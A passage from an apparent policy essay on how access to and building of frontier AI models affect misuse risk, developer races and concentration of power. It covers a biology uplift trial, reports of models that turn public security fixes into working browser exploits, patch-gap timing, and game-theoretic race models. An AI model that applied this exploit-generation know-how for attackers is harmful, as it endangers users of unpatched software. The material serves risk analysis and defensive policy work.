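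Anton Leicht's *Cut Off* considers the opposite situation, in which access becomes scarce. He expects developers and the US government to restrict frontier models for three reasons: the risk of misuse and distillation, a shortage of compute, and the temptation to use access as leverage in other disputes. He argues that other countries should therefore offer data-centre sites and cheap energy in exchange for guaranteed access, and keep some ability to build in case the guarantees fail. When he wrote the paper, he didn't think these countries could solve the problem by building frontier systems themselves. In a later interview with Tom Reed, he proposed that allied democracies build them, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, around three times the annual rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

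The prediction about access has held up better than the one about building. In April OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about attempts to copy their models, and a White House memorandum promised help against industrial-scale distillation. In June the US restriction on Fable 5 cut off its foreign users. Commentators then proposed several responses that don't involve training a model. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, discusses a coalition that would use the Dutch, Korean and Japanese parts of the chip supply chain to bargain for access. Forethought suggests hosting data centres, adopting AI widely enough to make a cut-off costly, and buying shares in the developers. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* (2026) proposes that countries turn to China if the United States refuses them adequate access. These are all proposals, as is Leicht's. Restricting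 access clearly creates demand for an alternative, but a government can meet that demand without building advanced AI itself.

China is the strongest case for Leicht's mechanism. Its companies have faced American chip controls since 2022 and have no authorised access to Claude, yet several train models that are within months of the frontier. In July Xi Jinping publicly committed the country's AI industry to open source and global diffusion. But Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to build, and some apparently obtained American models' outputs despite the restrictions, so it's unclear how much of their progress was a response to restriction.

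The two effects of restriction also work at different speeds. Closing a service stops distillation within days, while a new national project takes years to assemble chips, data and staff. The same policy could therefore reduce the number of builders at first and increase it later. A measure that gives B and U one fixed correlation would be wrong for at least one of those periods.

The delays below are rough judgements based on these cases.

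| Link | Direction | Delay | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a closed model | More use, more building | Days to collect outputs, months to train on them | Only for future models; the data and trained weights remain |
| Further training on an open-weight base | More use, more base-dependent development | Weeks to months | Not for published bases, but suppliers can withhold the next one |
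| Theft of weights | One actor's model becomes another's to use | Immediate, given the hardware | No |
| AI research automation | Use of the best internal model, more building | Already under way; size of the effect unknown | Partly: a developer can withdraw access, but not past findings |
| Publication of weights | Building becomes use by others | Days | No |
| Good models available to all | More use, less reason to build | One or more investment cycles | Yes, though rebuilding a team takes years |
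| Cheap rivals to closed models | More use, less money for frontier training | One or more funding rounds | Yes, if profits recover |
| Restricted access | Less use, less distillation | Days to months | Yes, by reopening access |
| Restricted access | Less use, more reason to build | Years | Mostly not, once a capable team and cluster exist |

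## What misuse depends on

Misuse is deliberate harm done with a model by people outside the company that developed it, such as a gang that breaks into a hospital's computers or a cult that tries to make a pathogen. Its likelihood depends mainly on how many actors can use a model above some dangerous level of capability without the developer's supervision. The number who could build such a model matters little, because an attacker who can download one doesn't need to train one.

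The capability level at which a model becomes dangerous is fixed, so a model that can help a novice attack a power grid is still dangerous after a better model comes out. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls such a level a "fixed-capability target". To get N, the count for misuse, the analyst should therefore start from U(L, t) with L held constant and subtract the users whom a developer or host monitors and can cut off.

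### The chance that someone does it

Suppose that each of the N actors has the same chance p of causing a particular harm in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one actor doesn't cause it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a model of this kind to examine how long a civilisation would last once thousands or millions of people could end it. Nobody knows p for any serious harm, so the values below are illustrative.

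| Actors with unsupervised access (N) | Yearly chance if p = 0.0001 | Yearly chance if p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 500 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

Roughly 50 organisations might get a restricted model, and 10,000 is a modest guess for a downloadable one. While N × p is well below one, the risk of at least one attack rises almost in proportion to N. As N × p rises above one, the risk levels off because an attack is already close to certain. For a harm that can recur, such as ransomware, N × p is the better measure because it gives the expected number of attacks. At p = 0.0001, the expected number is one a year with 10,000 actors and ten a year with 100,000.

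The number of builders affects misuse mostly through the chance that one of them publishes the model's weights. Five more companies able to train the model would directly add only five to N, but any of them could also publish the weights, and then N might jump from 50 to 10,000. If each company with such a model has a one-in-five chance of publishing it in a given year, one company gives a 20% chance of a release and five give 67%. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that controlling which systems get developed and how they spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply. Once a model above the dangerous level is public, another builder adds very little to the risk of misuse.

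### Where the formula fails

Real actors differ in how likely they are to cause harm. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) handles this by choosing a reference probability and counting an actor who is six times as likely to cause the harm as six reference actors. Suppose that 9,990 of 10,000 users would never attack anyone and the other ten each have a 10% chance of succeeding in a given year. With a reference probability of 0.0001, each of the ten counts as 1,000 reference actors, so together they count as 10,000. The exact chance of at least one successful attack that year is 65%, close to the 63% for 10,000 identical actors.

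The difference matters when someone chooses who gets access. Vetting that excluded those ten people would cut the risk to zero but reduce N only from 10,000 to 9,990, while excluding 5,000 harmless people would halve N and leave the risk unchanged. Scenario writers who use a raw headcount will therefore misjudge any policy that selects users.

The average p also changes as access spreads. The first organisations to get a restricted model tend to be large companies with a lot to lose, so later users are probably more dangerous. If so, risk at first grows faster than N. Risk could instead grow more slowly than N if the most determined attackers get hold of a model early, through stolen accounts or stolen weights, and later users are mostly harmless.

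Actors' chances of success also aren't independent. One criminal may publish a working method that thousands of others copy, or one safeguard may stop everyone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a single safeguard, such as screening by companies that make DNA to order, blocks every attempt. If it doesn't, each actor has a 0.0002 chance of success, so the average is still 0.0001. With 50 actors the risk stays at 0.5%, but with 10,000 it drops from 63% to 43%. A shared obstacle therefore reduces the risk most when many people have access.

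Finally, the formula treats p as a constant, although defenders can use the same models to lower it. The formula also counts harm that would have happened anyway. If a group could already make a pathogen without AI, only the increase in its chance of success is attributable to the model. Measuring that increase requires comparing people who have a model with similar people who don't.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

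*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that made this comparison, the largest of its kind yet published. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Half of the participants could use the internet without language models, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

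The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is too small to draw a conclusion from.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and more than a doubling.

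The main result is weak evidence that models don't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study is better evidence about skill. Everyone with a model had unsupervised access in the relevant sense, yet about 95% didn't complete the core tasks. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices can't easily spot such errors. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, plausibly because videos show how to do the physical steps. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists get more from the same models because they can ask precise questions and reject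 bad answers. If so, giving a model to a million novices might add less risk than giving it to a few hundred trained biologists, a difference that can't be seen from the number of users alone.

The trial provides even less evidence about obtaining materials, because the researchers supplied them along with a fully equipped laboratory. They also simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into a complete project. A real attacker would have to get the materials and equipment and complete the whole project alone. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan propose intervening at these later steps through better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would work whether or not the attacker had used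 AI.

As a crude illustration, suppose that 10,000 people each had a 0.0001 chance of success in a year without a model, and that access to one multiplied that chance by 1.4. The yearly risk of at least one success would rise from 63% to 75%, so most of the risk would exist without the model. With the multiplier at the top of the trial's interval, the risk would reach 93%. Both figures apply only to models of mid-2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, people have become better at using them, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

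### Security fixes and working attacks

Cyberattacks don't require a laboratory or manual skill, so access to a model can make more difference. The evidence comes from the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing a security fix and users installing it. During that time, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, then attack people who still have the old version. Until recently, few people had the expertise to do this. Anthropic now considers that barrier largely gone, because its restricted Mythos Preview model built working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes.

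In October 2026 Epoch AI showed that an unrestricted model could do this too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3; the section on users gives the experiment's price. The model had only the information available when each new version of the browser came out, and up to 48 hours to find an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could have exposed the files and passwords of a user who merely visited a web page. No company hosting the model refused the work or intervened, although the researchers presented it as a security exercise. A host's customers can therefore be as unsupervised in practice as people who run the weights themselves, so an analyst should include them in N.

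The model supplied nearly all the skill and the materials cost about $1,000 per version, so access is much closer to being the real limit here than in the biology trial. But the experiment doesn't show that a novice could repeat it. Ament and colleagues set out to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, yet they are experienced researchers and spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and an offline copy of the environment. The first attacker to attempt this might spend a similar amount. If that attacker then shared the set-up, the next would pay only the $1,000, which is another reason actors aren't independent.

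The target mattered as well. The same researchers, using the same model, spent a similar sum on Google Chrome and didn't break it. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger model might change the Chrome result, and they make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

### Preparation time

When a closed model reaches a dangerous level, its developer can let defenders use it before open-weight models catch up. AISI calls this interval "preparation time", and on its tests of cyber skills it came to four to seven months. Toner's term is an "adaptation buffer". For the buffer to be long enough, defenders have to meet a simple condition:

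time to find the weakness + time to fix it + time to install the fix < time until attackers get the capability

Firefox is a good example of defenders using a new model to fix vulnerabilities. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of the model, according to a statement by Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, that Willison (2026) reproduced. Holley thought defenders at last had a chance to win "decisively". Browsers are well suited to this because one company can fix the software and send the fix to almost everyone. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so each could ship 17 to 30 updates during a lag of four to seven months.

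Yet GLM-5.3 attacked every version of Firefox that Ament and colleagues tried that autumn. The 271 fixes removed those flaws, but newer fixes revealed others. Defenders have months to find flaws before attackers get an equally good model, but once they publish a fix, they may have only hours or days before they face an attack based on it. A long lag before attackers get the model doesn't extend that second deadline, and the burst of fixes that early access makes possible gives attackers more to study.

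Most organisations are slower to fix flaws than browser makers. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) says that security teams often have to test a fix first, in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. Most attacks already use known flaws that the victims haven't patched. SecurityWeek reports, from Anthropic's figures, that Windows fixes typically take seven days to reach 90% of the computers in a managed fleet, which may not restart to complete the installation until day 11. Mythos Preview produced all eight of its complete attacks on Windows within 18 hours, though turning them into a real campaign would take further work. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update.

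Delivering fixes faster therefore helps more than a slightly longer lag. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready for release and shortening their time in test versions. Axios reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it tested safeguards. That delay leaves time for two weekly browser updates, but it would do little for a hospital that has to schedule downtime months ahead.

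Human vulnerability to disease can't be patched the way a software flaw can. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect leading models to help defenders find software flaws before weaker models exploit them, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model. Governments can still prepare by stocking protective equipment, watching for outbreaks, screening DNA orders and building factories able to make vaccines quickly. Toner lists most of these measures, while noting that she isn't a biosecurity expert. Some take years, so a lag of a few months is enough only if the work begins well before any model reaches the dangerous level. Toner therefore wants better forecasts of specific capabilities, so that defenders can start earlier.

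The buffer can also end without warning, because a new technique might make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Measuring the lag between releases would not reveal this.

### When building matters

Some dangerous models are cheap to train. Heim and Pilz give the example of specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts. Such a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, but it may need little computing power to train. For capabilities like this, the gap between who can build a model and who can use it shrinks or disappears. Keeping the weights private achieves little if many laboratories could train an equivalent, and a rule that applies only to very large training runs would not cover the model.

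The count of who can build then has to change too. Cost and chips exclude hardly anyone, so the limits are suitable data and people trained in both biology and machine learning. The earlier section's count, which starts with the price of a frontier run, would come to a few companies, when the true number might be in the hundreds or thousands, though no good public figure exists. An attacker with such a model would still need the materials and the laboratory skills that most of the novices lacked.

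States are the other exception. A government that wants to attack others covertly may not want to depend on a foreign company that can monitor it, or on public weights that its targets can also study. The ability to build matters when the state needs a more capable model than any it could download. For less demanding tasks, it can use open weights like everyone else.

Few states could do this, but each could add a lot to the total risk. If five states each had a 10% yearly chance of causing a given harm, the chance that at least one would cause it in a year would be 41%, about the same as for 5,000 of the reference actors in the table. The 10% is invented, and fear of retaliation might make the true figure far lower. Published evidence on such programmes is thin. Kapoor and Narayanan assert that adversaries, "especially nation-states", can match frontier capabilities within months, but they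 don't distinguish states that train their own models from states that copy, steal or download them. Scenario writers should therefore use judgement to estimate this risk separately from N, since a change in public access would hardly affect it.

### Limiting access or building resilience

People who agree that wide access creates a risk still disagree about what to do. One side wants to keep N small. Its premises are hard to reject: some people want to cause mass harm, a single success could kill thousands or millions, and no country can reliably stop every attempt. AISI adds that publishing a dangerous model's weights creates a permanent risk, because users can remove the safeguards. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang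 can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

Toner accepts the premises but rejects permanent limits on access, often called nonproliferation, because the cost of a given capability keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land had enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would still miss a growing number of them. She thinks limits on AI would weaken in the same way, because a capability that needs a world-class cluster today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

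Kapoor and Narayanan add that automated tools have for years found software flaws at a scale no human could match. The tools were free to everyone, and defenders ended up using them as standard equipment. The two also note that the US government tried to restrict encryption software, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They had already made resilience, which means improving the ability to withstand and recover from attacks from any source, their main answer to catastrophic risks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

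The comparison with older security tools is weaker than it looks, because those tools reported possible flaws and someone still needed expertise to turn a flaw into an attack. GLM-5.3 both found flaws and turned them into attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers taking down major shopping sites. They also concede that schools, hospitals and power grids remain badly defended, and that governments have a poor record of investing in resilience. This may be the best argument for limits, because a government can restrict a few companies quickly, whereas resilience depends on thousands of organisations doing dull work that many have put off for years.

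Another objection is that limits keep models from defenders too. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run. Saini's *Security and Vendor response* describes companies that pool the flaws found by frontier models and send the fixes to paying subscribers or approved members first. This secrecy shortens the patch gap for members, but a small charity running the same software has to wait. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that restrictions have moved the frontier of open models to China without reducing attacks, and that open models may be the only realistic basis for cyber defence in the near term for most states and companies.

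In practice the two sides overlap. Toner supports delaying open release of new capabilities as long as defenders use the time, and Kapoor and Narayanan allow that restricting access may help in the short run. Heim and Pilz want governments to prepare for the spread of dangerous capabilities and, in some cases, to delay it. The two sides mainly disagree about harms for which no defence could be ready in time. For those harms, the argument for resilience is much less persuasive, and it is worth giving up more for a longer delay. Engineered pathogens are a more plausible case than browser attacks, although the evidence that today's models help novices make them is much weaker.

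Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. In the formula, that means lowering p while N stays the same. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes the economic case for adaptation, arguing that the value of AI to a country depends on how much of the benefit is left after accidents, misuse and disruption.

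The formula also shows why delay and adaptation work better together. Suppose limits hold N at 50 for a year, then someone publishes the weights and N rises to 10,000. If p is still 0.0001, the yearly risk rises from 0.5% to 63%, and the delay has provided one safer year. If defenders have used that year to cut p to 0.00001, the risk rises only to about 10% and stays there until a more capable model or a new method of attack raises p again.

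## What races between developers and concentration of power depend on

A race to develop AI depends on how many actors can build close to the moving frontier and how close together they are, whereas misuse depends on how many people can use a model above a fixed level of capability. Adding users therefore doesn't add competitors to the race. A developer that fears losing may skip tests, safety research or security work to save time. Concentration of power, by contrast, gets worse when fewer actors can build or use the best models.

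### Giving up safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the race as a contest in which each team decides how much safety to give up. The rules are:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest net score, c − s, builds its AI first and wins.
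- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range µ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 1, dropping every precaution raises a team's score as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

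Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In one case, two teams race with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ µ, or one percentage point. Winning instead of the rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is 0.01 × s. But the team's own AI is also 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. This matters only if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss is 0.005. The gain and loss are equal at s = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

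With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time. The expected loss from the same cut falls to 0.002, the balance moves to s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In general, s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. More rivals make each team more careless because its own carelessness is less likely to affect the outcome.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a team with capability x chooses safety s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by e, because the runner-up would then have to take too much risk to overtake it. At e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with a lead of 0.2 and 20% with a lead of 0.8.

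These are the chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give at µ = 1:

| What teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row, and halving enmity lowers it. The risk is never higher when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, than when they do, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on µ and e.

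The effect of adding teams can also reverse. If capability matters much more than cutting corners (µ = 5), enmity is 0.5, and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the strongest of five is rarely weak. If teams know everyone's capability, the risk instead rises from 10% with two teams to 22% with five.

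Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams or building trust between them would usually help. But their model has a single finish line and a single decision about safety, and in it extra time never advances safety research. The percentages illustrate how the factors interact and don't estimate real risk.

### Models in which companies choose their speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a months-long race that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any company ruins all of them. With three companies, each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but it gets the full benefit of arriving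 earlier and a better chance of winning the market.

| Companies | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the rewards for arriving first until three companies would choose 50%. The table therefore starts from a pessimistic assumption. If the race between three companies carries a 25% risk instead, the common limit reduces it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The 0.06% is also close to a complete stop, partly because the companies in the model gain nothing from customers along the way and so lose little by waiting.

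The effect of adding companies depends on whether each one adds to the total danger at a given speed. Gan's main version assumes that it does not. If it does, the pressure on each company to race peaks at three companies and then weakens, although total risk still rises up to five.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result with firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they shift resources towards speed. Above a critical number, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect to end up worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

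These models differ on whether one company's restraint leads others to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to caution. In Gan's model, when one of three companies slows to the common limit, the other two reduce the share of compute they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a limit on all three would achieve.

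Gan's condition for rivals to match a small slowdown also depends on the number of companies, N. The prize for winning the market has to be worth more than N × (N − 2) times what a surviving company keeps anyway. That multiple is 0 for two companies, 3 for three and 15 for five, so two companies might slow each other down fairly easily, but five would need a much larger prize.

Seeing each other's progress can make it easier for developers in this kind of race to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, which improves at a fixed rate. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can hold back without any government forcing them to, because each wants to avoid disaster. At intermediate levels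 of danger, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder if a firm can hide its internal progress for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival responds.

This is consistent with the 2013 result. In that model no team can reward another's restraint, so a team can use what it knows only to judge how much safety it has to give up. Firms that can respond to each other can hold back for as long as their rivals do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the other side does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which reduces what an actor can gain by racing.

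### Whose agreement a slowdown needed in 2026

If races depend on builders near the frontier, a slowdown should need agreement from only those builders and very few others. Several leading companies began asking for a slowdown in 2026, which provides a rough test of this claim.

In July, employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued in their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures, that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Their views differed.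 John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, while Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposes three steps, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*: independent safety reviewers inside companies, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually global agreements. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit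 points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026).

Only a few companies' replies mattered. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta, the five developers whose compute Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Nvidia. Nobody sought the consent of the companies that host downloaded models or the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. This is only weak evidence for the claim, because the organisers chose whom to approach and no binding slowdown followed.

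A short list of developers makes an agreement between them easier to reach, but also easier to challenge in court. On 18 September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law and give customers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Cooperation on safety is easier to defend legally. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on it for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. Current and former US antitrust officials say companies can do such work without a special exemption. Lawyers suggest using the government's 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyber threats as a model, but, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out, it doesn't necessarily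 cover agreements about pace or release dates.

The accord doesn't address speed. Its signatories promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but there are no penalties. In Gan's model, the accord wouldn't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by speeding up. If audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the companies would also race harder, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, it would fall to 4%. On 3 December, the signatories agreed with the White House to have a team and an auditor by the end of the year and minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

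By then the leading companies had asked for more. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes several statements from 30 November. In a second essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies and a 60-to-90-day pause before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training runs or releases, because only a law could guarantee that everyone complied. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

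David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses make. Most of those businesses adapt someone else's model and aren't racing to build advanced AI, so a law aimed at that race could exempt them. Safety advocates reply that small downloadable models are dangerous too. Their argument is about misuse, which depends on how many actors can use advanced AI rather than how many can build it, and may need different rules.

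### How long a pause brings in more rivals

The length of a slowdown determines who has to agree to it. If the leaders pause for 90 days, any developer less than 90 days behind could catch up. On Epoch AI's index, even the shortest Chinese lag since 2023 was longer than that. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days in Raschka's comparison, and by that measure at least one Chinese company would also have to agree. The common limit in Gan's model makes the race 51 months longer. A slowdown of that length would need the agreement of nearly every serious developer in the world.

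Pauses can also add up. If the leading companies build two generations of models a year and lose a full 90 days each time while their rivals keep going, a seven-month lead would disappear in about 14 months. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since companies could do other work during a pause and followers that train on the leaders' outputs would have less to copy. Even so, an analyst who counts rivals for a race should set the distance from the frontier, d, based on how much time a leader might give up.

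China has shown little interest in joining a slowdown. Amodei's September essay proposed pacing along with tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, so that democracies would keep the largest possible lead. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering, and Xi Jinping didn't agree to a slowdown when he met Donald Trump that month. Trump had also rejected one, for fear of losing ground to China. In Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative outcome, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, and only the leader holds back. They think their results might apply to competition between the two countries. If so, self-interest would not lead China to slow down while it is still behind.

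### What fast followers do to the value of a lead

A follower that catches up quickly can either intensify a race or calm it. In the 2013 model, a close rival leaves the leader little room for safety, but that model assumes the winner gets everything. If a rival soon offers nearly the same product at a lower price, finishing first is worth less, and developers have less reason to take risks to do it.

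Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the calming effect. In the main version, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the market against a given rival by 2.5. Halving how much arrival dates matter in the market reduces this to about 1.6. Three companies would then spend 8% of their compute on capability research instead of 50%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. In the extreme case, where every company publishes all its findings immediately, no company can get ahead and they all slow to the common limit on their own. Open-weight releases fall well short of that because they come late and leave out much of the method.

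Cheap followers have taken a large share of use. In September, American models accounted for near 30% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, according to The Brussels Times. Their share had been about 70% a year earlier. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens for V4 Flash, while OpenAI charged $5 for GPT-5.5. American companies still dominated the expensive end of the market, where more of the revenue is. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept increasing their spending on compute, so there is no sign so far that followers have made the race less intense.

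One explanation is that the leaders expect a future lead to last much longer than the present one. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A follower four months behind would then trail the leader by three years of progress at those rates. A company that believes this has a strong reason to race even if its current models lose their advantage within months. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, and chip shortages or slow experiments could make the real jump much smaller.

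### Races to deploy

Armies and companies can also race to deploy AI, and this kind of race depends on who can use it. Two rival armies might buy the same model from one developer, and each might remove human checks for fear that the other would do so first. Counting developers would miss this race because only one is involved.

Forethought expects military competition to push states towards automation. It describes a scenario in which pressure to deploy quickly leaves robot soldiers without clear instructions for what to do when the head of state's orders conflict with the law. War, or the threat of it, could rush such decisions further. The scenario is based on reasoning, and there is little direct evidence on how armies behave once they have comparable models. The Boeing 737 Max is a partial precedent from civil industry. According to Homeland Security Newswire, pressure to catch up with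 Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, which led to deaths.

The 2013 formulas don't apply directly to a race to deploy, because such a race has no single winner and each user can have its own accident. The result about enmity probably still applies, since an army that trusts its neighbour has less reason to hurry. Having fewer builders helps only if the remaining ones keep their weights private and restrict what their customers do.

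### Few builders and exclusive access

The recommendation to merge teams looks much worse when concentration of power is also considered. If a single company or government agency does all the frontier development, there is no race, but no one else can match that organization's capabilities.

How dangerous it is for only a few companies to build frontier AI depends on who can use their best models. If two companies did all the frontier training and sold each new model to everyone on the day they finished it, they would have the market power to raise prices, but their staff would have no better AI than a newspaper, a court or a rival firm. If the same two companies kept their best models to themselves, a small group could have weapons research, hacking and planning abilities that nobody else could match.

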